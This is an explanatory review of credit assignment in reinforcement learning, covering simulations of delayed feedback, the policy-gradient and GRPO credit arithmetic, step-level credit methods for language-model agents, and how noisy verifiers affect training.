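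In the version published in 2009, *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, all four rules reliably found the best split when the manager judged the delay correctly. The earlier paper was more cautious, noting that even a correctly dated result can be stale, because it shows which way the manager should have moved several periods ago, and the manager has since moved.

Late feedback becomes wicked when the learner attributes it to the wrong decision. This seldom happens in language model training, because the training program stores each rollout with its reward.

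### Each extra period multiplies the work

A delay filled with further decisions is hard to learn from even when the learner knows exactly how long it is. In Rahmandad (2008), *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, a simulated organisation chooses 0, 1 or 2 in every period. Its payoff depends on the current choice, a₀, and the K choices before it:

payoff = (a₀ ÷ 2) × (1 − a₁ ÷ 2) × … × (1 − a_K ÷ 2)

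The task resembles farming a field that needs rest. Harvesting (a choice of 2) produces a payoff only if the farmer has left the field alone (a choice of 0) for long enough. The best policy is to choose 0 for K periods, earning nothing, and then choose 2 for a payoff of 1. The best possible average is therefore 1/(K + 1) per period, or 0.2 if K is 4. An organisation that always chooses 1 earns only 1/32, or about 0.03, but earns it every period.

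To know what a choice will earn, the organisation must consider its last K choices. With three options in each period, there are 3^K possible histories: 3 when K is 1, 81 when K is 4, and 729 when K is 6. The number of histories grows with the number of intervening decisions, regardless of how long each period lasts.

Rahmandad simulated 1,000 organisations and tuned the learning rule separately for each delay to give it the best chance. The last column of the table comes from separate runs in which the organisations had to try their options evenly for the first 60 per cent of the time.

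| Delay (K) | Possible histories | Periods until performance settled | Found the best policy | Found it after forced exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 64 | 76% | 95% |
| 2 | 9 | 97 | 30% | 97% |
| 4 | 81 | 870 | 2.5% | 96% |
| 6 | 729 | 9,065 | 1.3% | 84% |

Each added period of delay multiplied the learning time by about 2.8, close to the threefold increase in the number of possible histories. But the size of the problem doesn't explain why so few organisations found the best policy, since most found it when they had to keep exploring. Those runs were also one and a half to four times as long, which accounts for some of the difference. Rahmandad attributes the failures to early impatience. The waiting periods yield nothing, so the organisation rates them poorly and abandons them before it has completed the sequence and learned its value. It then settles into another repeating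 cycle that yields a little. In ten sample runs with a delay of 4, every organisation settled into a repeating cycle, but only one found the best cycle.

Forced exploration fixes the problem, but it takes many trials. With a delay of 6, it took 14,400 periods, which is 1,200 years for a firm that makes one such decision a month. A computer can run that many trials quickly if the task itself runs on a computer, but not if each trial takes a month of real time.

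Exploring again later may not help either. In one set of simulations, Rahmandad changed the payoffs halfway through and made some organisations as open to experiment as they had been at the start. By the end, fewer than 1 per cent had found the new best policy, whether or not they had explored again, because they still relied on their old estimates.

### Quick returns in a simulated firm

These results all come from simulated learners, with learning rules that a researcher chose. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2023) reports two experiments with people. Participants ran a simulated service firm, similar to an airline or a chain of shops. One workable strategy, the "low road", keeps wages down and jobs simple, and shows results quickly. The "high road" pays and trains people better, but it costs money at first and takes longer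 to pay off.

*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, an earlier conference paper from 2018, describes an experiment with members of the public. The researchers recruited 859 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Only a third passed a strict test of attention and understanding, and 249 of those completed the experiment attentively. This screening makes it less likely that carelessness explains the results. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a simulated firm with short or long delays, and with or without noise in its results. Participants ran the firm four times, setting pay and the structure of work for 24 simulated quarters each time, and then named the strategy they thought would earn most in the long run. The high road was 50 per cent more profitable.

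Longer delays moved people's final strategies towards the low road, in both pay and the structure of work. They also reduced the performance of those strategies by an estimated 3,448 (standard error 1,007). The paper doesn't state the unit or the average performance, so the figure is most useful for comparison with the effect of noise. Noise reduced performance by 1,603 (standard error 546) when delays were short and by only about 230 when they were long, a difference of 1,373.

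The effect of delay is well supported. The finding that noise matters mainly when delays are short is less secure, because the estimate behind it (the 1,373) has a standard error of 753 and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The finding still makes sense, since people who had already missed the high road because of the delay had less to lose from noise. Delay, noise and personal characteristics such as age and education together accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in performance.

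Rahmandad and Gary report that experienced managers also favoured quick returns. They were more confident than the general participants in the strategies they already believed in, and did worse when the simulated firm didn't work as they expected. If real firms reward the low road early and the high road late, some of that confidence may have come from quick returns.

The experimental results differ from those of Rahmandad's earlier simulations on one point. In the simulations, delays made organisations differ more, because each got stuck in its own cycle. In the experiment, according to the 2018 paper, delays made firms more alike, because most people converged on the same inefficient strategy. This is probably because the simulated organisations had many mediocre cycles to get stuck in, whereas the participants had one obvious way to make money soon.

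### Knowing when a position is good

A learner need not wait for the final payoff if it can recognise a promising position on the way. A chess player who wins a rook, for example, feels encouraged long before checkmate. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004) measured how much this helps in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*. Their simulated organisation faces the equivalent of ten on/off switches, and only one of the 1,024 possible positions, with every switch on, earns anything. The organisation can flip one switch or none in each period, and it cannot tell how close it is to the goal. The first search takes more than 1,000 periods on average. The organisation then starts again from a random position, keeping what it has learned.

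Denrell and colleagues simulated organisations searching for the correct setting of ten switches. An organisation that learned only from the final payoff learned only about the last step. After 100 searches, it knew what to do when one switch was wrong but moved at random everywhere else, and it still needed about 192 periods to reach the goal. A second organisation also gave credit to any move that led to a position it already valued, so value spread outwards from the goal one step at a time. After 100 searches, it needed about 22 periods. Starting with all ten switches wrong, it needed 32, compared with nearly 200 for the first organisation. The second organisation was still not an expert, because a random start is on average only five switches from the goal.

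Denrell and colleagues compare such partial knowledge to a defective safe, an example from the economist Herbert Simon. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each has 100^10 combinations. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, a thief needs only about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in total.

Denrell and colleagues also tested giving credit to the last 30 moves before a success instead of only the last one. Search times fell faster at first but then levelled off, and the organisation that gave credit only one step back eventually reached the goal faster. The first successful search is mostly aimless, so its last 30 moves include many detours. The organisation always takes whichever move it values most, so once a detour has received credit, it tends to repeat it. These detours are superstitions, because the organisation would reach the goal sooner without them. When the organisation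 gave credit only one step back, 92 per cent of the moves it made from experience brought it closer to the goal.

Superstitions of this kind are hard to remove without hurting performance. In one simulation, in which credit ran back 50 steps, Denrell and colleagues replaced a tenth of the staff halfway through with newcomers who knew nothing. Search times rose about tenfold, to more than 300 periods. The newcomers eventually found shorter routes, but these saved only a few periods per search in the long run.

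### When a little advice is worse than none

All these simulated learners start with little or no knowledge. Real organisations have manuals, consultants and established procedures, and a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, a later article in *Organization Science*, adds outside knowledge to a labyrinth like Denrell's. The learner gets clues about what to do at certain points and otherwise learns by trial and error.

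More clues generally helped, but learners with only a few sometimes did worse than learners with none. A clue gives the right move at only one point on the route, and the learner has to find the rest. A learner two moves from the goal may head for a clue five moves away, because it already values the clue and hasn't yet discovered the goal. It then gets better at reaching the clue and leaves the better route unexplored. Fang and Levinthal (2009), in *Near-Term Liability of Exploitation*, had reached the related conclusion that when a problem has several stages and the learner understands only part of it, acting on what looks best can produce worse results than exploring.

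The simulations suggest that a map with only a few places marked can be worse than none. The psychologist Karl Weick used to tell a well-known story that suggests the opposite, about soldiers lost in the Alps who found their way back with a map of the Pyrenees. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* suggests withholding clues until the learner has gained some experience of its own. Developers can't withhold what a language model has already absorbed from text, but they can choose when to introduce hints or rewards for intermediate steps.

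## One result for a task of many steps

A coding agent works in turns. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and a command, such as one to open a file or run a script, and then reads the output. In the software repairs that Zhang reports, the agent receives a single pass or fail for about 64 turns.

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish a task's horizon, the number of decisions it requires, from the amount of text a model can take in at once. The horizon matters more for credit assignment. After reviewing 1,547 papers, they conclude that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as the horizon grows. This is broadly right, but models do learn from such results.

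In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) started with a model that fixed about 11 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software faults. Further training on 6,548 of the model's own successful attempts raised this to about 20 per cent. They then used reinforcement learning, with ten attempts at each bug. An attempt earned 1 if its repair passed the tests and 0 if it didn't, minus a penalty for running past ten turns. By their formula, a pass in 64 turns earned only 0.23 once attempts could run to 80 turns. After more than 100 rounds, the agent fixed 39 per cent. The improvement carried over to two sets of bugs kept out of training, where the agent fixed 35 and 32 per cent, up from 23 and 21 per cent before reinforcement learning.

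### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the policy's average reward, which is a sum over every attempt the policy might make:

average reward = Σ P(attempt) × R(attempt)

R is the attempt's reward. P is the attempt's probability, which is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Training can change only the policy's probabilities.

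The gradient of the average reward is the direction in which to move the network's parameters to raise that average fastest. The reward for a given attempt doesn't depend on the parameters, so only P changes. A standard rule of calculus gives:

gradient of P = P × gradient of log P

Taking the logarithm turns the long product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on the parameters either. Writing π for the policy's probabilities, this leaves:

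gradient = average over attempts of [ R × Σ gradient of log π(action | history) ]

A training program can estimate the policy gradient without a model of how the environment works. It runs some attempts, multiplies each attempt's reward by the sum of the gradients of its actions' log probabilities, and averages the results.

Subtracting the same number from every reward makes no difference on average. The policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so raising one action means lowering others, and the gradient of log π averages out to zero over the actions available. GRPO uses this freedom when it subtracts the group mean to get the advantage. The contribution of one attempt becomes:

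advantage × Σ gradient of log π(token | text so far)

The advantage stands outside the sum, so every token the model wrote in that attempt gets the same credit.

GRPO's average update isn't exactly the policy gradient. When rewards are pass or fail, dividing by their standard deviation changes the size of each task's average step but not its direction. Limiting how far the policy can move in one round also adds a small bias.

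### Why equal credit can work

In any single attempt, giving every turn equal credit is wrong. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCAP* that it rewards harmful turns in successful attempts and penalises useful ones in failures. In their example, an agent has to remove a song from every playlist. It removes the song from one playlist but overlooks another that it has already seen. If the attempt fails, the correct deletion gets the same negative advantage as the oversight.

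Over many attempts, however, the errors cancel. Suppose the agent reproduces the bug in its third turn in some attempts and skips this step in others. What happens afterwards varies from attempt to attempt, and some of those that skip the step will pass anyway. Averaged over all of this, the credit for an action comes down to a simple difference:

average credit = chance of success after the action − chance of success just before it

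A needless second look at the folder doesn't change the chance of success, so its average credit is zero. Reproducing the bug raises the chance, so its average credit is positive. These two kinds of action can't be told apart from a single attempt. The waiter who tossed a coin to decide which tables got good service could learn whether it raised tips. A policy that chooses its actions partly at random runs a similar experiment in every attempt.

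The average is right only if the attempts are a fair sample of what the policy does. Golubev and colleagues encountered two ways the sample can become biased. The first is discarding attempts that exceed the maximum length, which many developers do in the hope of making the reward less noisy. The agent was often stuck in a loop in these attempts, so discarding them removes failures that would discourage looping. The second arose by accident, when a software upgrade in the middle of training switched on a filter that excluded unlikely tokens as the model wrote its attempts. Scores improved at first, then declined within five to ten rounds, and recovered after the team switched the filter off.

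### Fifty choices, one of which matters

To see how many attempts the cancelling takes, suppose a task has 50 two-way choices and the policy makes each one at random. Only one choice affects the result. Its right option gives a 70 per cent chance of success and its wrong option 30 per cent, so the correlation between this choice and the result is 0.4.

GRPO's update to each choice is proportional to the correlation between that choice and the result in the sampled attempts. A useless choice has a true correlation of zero, but its correlation in a small sample will rarely be exactly zero. With 49 useless choices, at least one is likely to look useful by chance.

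| Attempts | Correlation of the choice that matters | Strongest chance correlation among the other 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.4, give or take 0.16 | about 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 0.4, give or take 0.03 | about 0.08 |

With 32 attempts, the strongest push will often go to a choice that does nothing. With 1,024, the choice that matters stands out clearly.

The false pushes also add up. With 32 attempts, each useless choice typically gets a push of about 0.18 in either direction. Combined as independent errors, the 49 false pushes come to √49 × 0.18, or about 1.2, three times the true push. With 1,024 attempts they come to 0.22, about half the true push. In this example the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the number of useless choices, so a task with twice as many needs twice as many attempts to keep the same ratio of noise to true push.

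Actions do not necessarily become harder to judge in proportion to the length of the task. Zhang says in one place that the signal for each action is roughly 100 times worse in a task of 100 turns, but later rejects any multiplier based on length alone. The later position is better, because adding useless choices to the example changes neither the push on the important choice nor the error in that push. The added choices only make it more likely that a useless one will, by chance, get a push that rivals the important one's.

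Longer tasks weaken the signal when success depends on more of their steps. If all 50 choices were independent and mattered equally, no choice's correlation with the result could exceed 1/√50, or about 0.14. That is less than the correlation that chance alone typically produces in 32 attempts.

Ten attempts, the group size that Golubev and colleagues used, would be far too few on their own to tell a real effect from chance. If half of them passed, the strongest chance correlation among the 49 would usually be around 0.8. But in the first stage of training, each round covered 300 bugs, or 3,000 attempts. Averaging over all these attempts helps isolate the effect of a habit that applies to most bugs, such as reproducing the fault first, but not the effect of a decision that arises in only one bug.

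Long tasks can also leave less data to average. *SWE-Master* (2026), which covers four collections of coding problems, reports that the share of solved problems falls as the number of turns rises, and that most solved attempts take between 20 and 60 turns. Harder bugs probably take more turns, so this doesn't show that length itself lowers the success rate. But if an agent fixes a hard bug only 5 per cent of the time, all the attempts will fail in 60 per cent of groups of ten, and the agent learns nothing from those groups.

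### When the policy stops varying

The calculation assumes that the policy keeps choosing at random as evidence accumulates. In practice, each update makes some options more likely, and the updated policy generates the next attempts.

When a choice doesn't affect the outcome, later evidence doesn't correct the policy's preference. The probability of each option drifts by chance until one dominates, and the policy then tends to keep that preference because the other option rarely appears. Once the policy takes one option 95 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of ten-attempt groups will contain only that option. The resulting habit comes from chance correlation and may do little harm.

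The greater danger is that the same thing happens to the choice that matters. In a group of ten attempts, there is nearly a one in ten chance that the wrong option will look better. A small step in the wrong direction is easily reversed, but several large ones could reduce the right option's probability to 1 per cent. Fewer than one group in ten would then contain it, and the average push in its favour would be about 25 times weaker than at the start. The policy could still recover slowly, but not if the probability were effectively zero.

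The averaging therefore has to finish before the policy settles. Small updates help for the same reason that correcting by a tenth of each error helped a person predict from noisy cues.

Golubev and colleagues also loosened a limit on how much training can raise an action's probability in one round. The limit is normally 20 per cent of the action's current probability. An action at 50 per cent can climb to 60, but one at 1 per cent can reach only 1.2, so the limit restricts rare actions most. They raised it to 30 per cent in the first stage of training and 26 per cent in the second. Their final agent's attempts still varied usefully, fixing 39 per cent of bugs on an average attempt but 58 per cent at least once in ten attempts.

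Other agents have narrowed their behavior too far. Zhang describes an "echo trap" found in the agent-training project RAGEN, in which agents trained with GRPO repeated the same actions, such as calling one tool again and again with the same inputs. RAGEN's developers blamed noisy credit assignment, which fits the arithmetic, but one project can't show how common the trap is.

### Delay in earlier reinforcement learning

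Researchers studied delayed rewards long before anyone used them to train language models. A learner can wait until the end and credit each action with the whole return, as GRPO does. Or it can bootstrap, adjusting its estimate for each position towards its estimate for the next one. The second simulated organisation in the ten-switch problem learned by bootstrapping, with value spreading outwards from the goal.

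In their 2019 paper on a method called RUDDER, Arjona-Medina and colleagues argued that delayed rewards make bootstrapping slower to correct its errors and increase the variance of learning from whole returns.

The estimates for early turns rise slowly. Suppose an agent repeats the same successful path of 64 turns. Every estimate starts at 0, and each success moves it a tenth of the way towards the next turn's estimate, or towards the reward of 1 for the last turn. The first success raises the last turn's estimate to 0.1, and the second raises the estimate for the turn before it to 0.01. The first correction to reach the tenth turn from the end is one ten-billionth. The last turn's estimate passes 0.5 after seven successes, but the first turn's takes about 640.

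Learning from whole returns avoids this, because it credits the first turn with the final result immediately. But it also credits that turn with the effects of everything else that influenced the result. If each of 64 later steps adds an independent random amount with a variance of 1, the return has a variance of 64. A pass or fail result scored 0 or 1 can't become this noisy, since its variance never exceeds 0.25, but the effect of an early action may be small even compared with that noise.

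RUDDER's remedy was to train a second network to predict the final return from an unfinished attempt. Each step then gets credit for the change in the prediction:

credit for a step = prediction after it − prediction before it

If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when a coding agent finds the faulty line, that step immediately receives a reward of 0.4. The method moves the final reward to earlier steps without judging those steps separately, so its rewards are only as accurate as the predictor. Zhang traces several recent methods for language models to this idea.

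### What would count as the right credit

A predictor may notice that agents who open a certain file usually succeed, without knowing whether opening it helped. Zhang therefore defines credit as a comparison between two actions taken from the same restored state:

credit = average result after the actual action − average result after the alternative

Suppose a coding agent rewrites a function in turn 12, and the researchers want to know whether reading the tests first would have been better. They restore the files, the running processes and everything else that could affect the outcome to their state just before turn 12. Then they let the agent finish the task 20 times after rewriting the function and 20 times after reading the tests. If 12 of the first group and 7 of the second succeed, the estimated credit for rewriting is 0.60 − 0.35, or 0.25.

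The estimate is right on average if both groups continue under the same policy, limits and verifier, but it is rough, with a standard error of about 0.15. Judging this one turn took 40 continuations, so judging all 64 turns would take 2,560. The credit an action gets also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Rewriting the function may look better than doing nothing but worse than reading the tests.

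Restoring the state is practical for software, at least. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes a system that returns a coding environment to the point just before a chosen step and has the agent try a different step. It is meant to find better repairs efficiently, but an experimenter could also use it to measure credit. Giving the model the earlier text again isn't enough, because that doesn't restore the files or the state of a website. Zhang also advises repeating supposedly identical continuations to see how much they differ by chance.

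Without a restored state, a record of what happened may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves this by describing two worlds that produce the same record. In a made-up case that illustrates the proof, an agent looks after a server that has hung on half of all days. The agent can see whether the server has hung on a screen, but the written log doesn't capture what the screen shows. The agent restarts the server on exactly the days it has hung, and the task always succeeds.

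| Server | What the agent did | Result | Other action, first world | Other action, second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hung | Restarted it | Success | Failure | Success |
| Healthy | Left it alone | Success | Success | Failure |

In the first world, restarting always works, while leaving the server alone fails whenever it has hung. Restarting therefore raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points on average. In the second world, a hung server recovers without help, and restarting a healthy one makes the task fail, so restarting lowers the chance of success by 50 points. Both worlds produce the same log, so no amount of logged data is enough to determine whether restarting helps or hurts.

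This doesn't contradict the argument that equal credit works on average. In the proof, the agent's action depends on something missing from the log, and the agent never tries the other action in the same circumstances. During training, the policy chooses at random given the text it sees, so hidden facts about the server can influence its choice only through that text. The proof applies to any person or model that judges actions afterwards from an incomplete record.

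### Judging actions in hindsight

Several recent methods try to use the final result to assign credit to individual steps more accurately, without running thousands of continuations. Researchers have mostly tested them on two simulated environments. ALFWorld sets household tasks in text, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it somewhere, and allows up to 50 steps. In WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, typically within 15 steps.

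One family of methods starts from the known ending and asks whether it makes an earlier action look more likely:

hindsight ratio = P(action | history, success) ÷ P(action | history)

In the task with 50 choices, the policy takes the right option half the time, but 70 per cent of successful attempts contain it, so its ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4. The wrong option has a ratio of 0.6, and both options of a useless choice have a ratio of 1.

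In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the model estimate the ratio. After a successful attempt, they add its final state to the prompt and calculate the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. They divide each probability by the average for the whole attempt and use the result to adjust GRPO's credit. The extra calculation took about 8 per cent of training time. Agents trained this way on WebShop took about 5.8 steps per attempt, against 7.8 with GRPO, which suggests the method discourages needless actions.

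However, the shortcut in the denominator gives obvious actions too much credit. The exact ratio compares the probability of an action with and without knowledge of the ending, whereas the method compares it with the probabilities of other actions in the same attempt. An obvious action, to which the model gives a probability of 0.95 either way, should have a ratio of 1, but it will score above average and get extra credit. Zhang objects more broadly that knowing how an attempt ended doesn't separate a good decision from a lucky one. *RELACE* (2026) describes a similar technique in which the prompt presents the final observation as the agent's goal. It has the same weakness, because the judgement still comes from the model.

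*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) avoids querying the model. It uses Bayes' rule to show that the hindsight ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. The ratio is therefore another way of writing the quantity that equal credit estimates by averaging, so hindsight provides no new kind of evidence.

Zhu and colleagues estimate the chance of success before and after an action by pooling a group's attempts into a map, with identical situations merged into a single point. They then work backwards from the successes, so a failed attempt can contribute if it passes through situations from which others succeeded. They report gains of up to 24.6 percentage points over GRPO on ALFWorld. Their derivation assumes that an action always has the same effect in the same situation. If a website sometimes fails to load, the change in the chance of success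 reflects that bad luck as well as the action.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) compares successes with failures more directly. Its search agent summarises its work as it goes and cites the turns that provided important evidence. If at least two successful attempts at a question cite similar searches, and no failed attempt does, those searches get extra credit. Searches that failed attempts also cite get no extra credit. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method beat the best alternative by 8.5 percentage points on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions. The test set had only 83 questions, so the difference is about seven questions.

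### Mixing two kinds of credit

A second family of methods keeps GRPO's credit for the whole attempt and adds credit for each step. The step-level part usually comes from GiGPO, a 2025 method that looks for situations that several attempts at a task reached. If the model faced the same closed fridge in four attempts, GiGPO compares the later results of the attempts where it opened the fridge with those where it walked away. This resembles Zhang's restored state, except that the situations match by chance and may have different histories.

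Step-level credit is more specific but relies on fewer comparisons. GiGPO mixes the two in fixed proportions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which varies the mixture from turn to turn:

credit = (1 − λ) × attempt-level credit + λ × step-level credit

λ = 0.5 + 0.25 × surprise, up to a maximum of 1

Surprise measures how improbable the model's response was, relative to the average for that attempt. A turn of average surprise gets 75 per cent of its credit from the step-level comparison, and a turn twice as surprising gets all its credit from that comparison. The reasoning is that an improbable response often marks a point where the model had real alternatives and the choice between them may have mattered.

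The table shows success rates, in per cent, for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. HCAPO is Tan and colleagues' method.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 or 67.4 | 72.8 or 75.2 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

The two papers quote different WebShop results for GiGPO, and both took their GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier publications instead of training those methods again. With step-level credit switched off, GACA's 1.5B system is close to GRPO, but it still reached 85.9 per cent on ALFWorld, compared with the published 72.8 for GRPO. So more than half of the 24-point gap between GRPO and GACA in the first column probably comes from differences in the training set-up, such as longer training and the choice of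 the best checkpoint.

Comparisons within that system are more informative. Step-level credit alone reached 84.6 per cent success, the best fixed mixture 93.1 and the adaptive mixture 96.9. When the developers randomly shuffled the weights among the turns of each attempt, success fell to 88.5 per cent. Combining the two kinds of credit clearly helped, since every fixed mixture they tried beat either kind alone. The further gain from adapting the mixture is less certain, because it amounts to about five tasks out of 128 and the main results come from a single trained model of each size, at the checkpoint that scored best in evaluation.

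Weak comparisons of this kind are common. Zhang examined 42 papers on credit assignment in detail and found that only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget across the methods they compared. Only ten repeated the training to see how much the results varied.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a coding agent with 64 turns. ALFWorld and WebShop are small worlds where different attempts often reach exactly the same situation. Zhong and colleagues note that such overlap can become rare in more open-ended tasks, and they use process rewards instead, which add new judgements of individual steps. Two attempts to fix the same bug will seldom leave a repository in the same state after 30 turns, so a method that needs matching situations would have little to compare.

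## Random errors in the reward

All these methods of assigning credit treat the final reward as correct, but verifiers make mistakes. A false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward, and a false negative is a right answer that doesn't. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such mistakes. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems, one rule-based verifier rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones.

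Youden's J, the share of right results rewarded minus the share of wrong results rewarded, is therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. If the errors are random, a model should still be able to learn from a checker that approves a third of wrong answers, only more slowly. "Random" here means that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Errors that a model can learn to trigger have quite different effects.

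### How J sets the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to a model that learns by GRPO. Take one question, and let w be the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The average reward is then:

average reward = share of right answers rewarded − J × w

Each reward is 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is:

σ = √(average reward × (1 − average reward))

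Right answers receive J more reward than wrong ones on average. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the average advantage of a right answer is J/σ higher than that of a wrong one.

This gap changes the odds that the policy gives a wrong answer. It can do so only if the policy produces both kinds of answer, which brings in a factor of w(1 − w). Turning a change in the odds into a change in the share brings in the same factor again, because a share close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the odds change. The result is:

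change in w per update = −(step size) × (J ÷ σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the outcome. Wrong answers become rarer if J is above 0 and eventually dominate if it is below 0. If J is exactly 0, the policy drifts only by chance.

Suppose half of the model's answers are wrong, and the verifier rewards 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. The table compares this verifier with a perfect one. The last two rows come from adding up the changes over many updates.

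| | Perfect verifier | Noisy verifier |
|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.50 | 0.497 |
| Advantage gap (J ÷ σ) | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Relative speed at the start | 1 | 0.70 |
| Relative time until 10% of answers are wrong | 1 | 1.5 |
| Relative time until 1% of answers are wrong | 1 | 2.6 |

At the start, the speed is almost exactly proportional to J. Later, training with the noisy verifier falls further behind. When nearly all answers are right, a perfect verifier gives nearly the same reward every time, so σ is tiny and GRPO magnifies the rare failure. The noisy verifier still rejects a tenth of the right answers, so σ never falls below 0.3. Rad and colleagues say that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed, which is a fair estimate for the early stages but too low for the last few percentage points.

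The paper's conclusion, "rate, not fate", is that noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. This assumes that the error rates stay fixed, updates are small, and groups are large enough for averages to be reliable. It also assumes that the model learns each question separately, that nothing holds it near its starting point, and that it occasionally gets the question right. If it never does, w is 1, so the factor w(1 − w) is 0 and the policy never moves.

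The same equations also imply that when several methods lead to the right answer, the one that was most common at the start displaces the others, even with a perfect verifier.

### Tests on code

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write Python programs on 10,239 problems. They ran tests to check which attempts were right, then corrupted the results at random, at chosen rates. Training lasted 1,410 updates, with groups of eight attempts. Each row below averages five runs on 594 separate problems, of which the untrained model solved about 12.8 per cent.

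The predicted speeds come from putting that 12.8 per cent into the equation, which assumes the model did about as well on the training problems.

| J | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Predicted initial speed | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 0.52 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 0.52 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
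| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 0.23 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | −0.07 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. The equation also helps explain why the two verifiers with a J of 0.3 did not do equally well, which might seem to be evidence against it. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to the speed of learning when few wrong answers remain, but their theory predicts an advantage in that stage for the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse. The early stage explains the difference better, because when the model is wrong seven times out of eight, the lenient verifier rewards many wrong answers, and these outnumber the few right ones.

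However, the reversal is much faster than the equation predicts. With a J of −0.1, the model should move at about a fifteenth of the clean run's speed, yet it lost nearly everything in the time the clean run took to gain 8 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as 0. Right answers that run too long then count as failures, which pushes the true J below the intended one.

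The experiment stopped after two passes through the problems, so it doesn't show whether noise changes the final result. At that point the scores were still in order of J, and the run without noise scored highest.

### Tests on mathematics

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, so that right answers to those questions earned 0 and wrong answers earned 1. The model's MATH-500 score still peaked at 72.02 per cent during training, compared with a peak of 75.85 per cent when all rewards were correct. When they reversed half of the rewards, training failed.

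This agrees with the theory, since J is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in one case and 0 in the other. The model must have learned habits that help on many questions, rather than learning each question separately, because it would have seen few questions twice. The published curves cover 150 updates with batches of 128, or at most 19,200 questions from a collection of 57,000. The reward reinforced these habits on 60 per cent of questions and discouraged them on 40 per cent.

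Much of the rise from 5 to 72 per cent probably came from learning two habits, finishing an answer and putting it where the checker looks for it. The untrained model scored only about 5 per cent in this experiment, but *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured 41.6 per cent for the same untrained model with a different prompt. (The lead author is not the Shao who introduced GRPO.)

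Lv and colleagues also tried a reward that never checked answers. It rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases, such as "we know that" and "let me check", and penalised repetition. The score peaked at 70.21 per cent, then fell as the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space. A reward that was wrong on 40 per cent of questions peaked only about 2 points higher. Lv and colleagues conclude that training mostly brings out reasoning the model had already learned. That conclusion is sensible, and it implies that the experiment is a weak test of how well a model can learn something new from noisy rewards.

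Other models do less well. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, collapsed in the same study when 30 per cent of rewards were reversed, even though J was 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning. Lv and colleagues blame the model's weak reasoning, which might matter for a statistical reason. With 30 per cent of rewards reversed, the correlation between being right and being rewarded is 0.4 for a model that is right half the time, but only about 0.19 for one that is right 5 per cent of the time. A weak model therefore needs many more attempts to average out the noise, and it may learn faulty behaviour before then.

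How errors are distributed within a group also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which reversing all the rewards in up to 15 per cent of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10 per cent of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had instead assumed that errors on individual answers would hardly matter.

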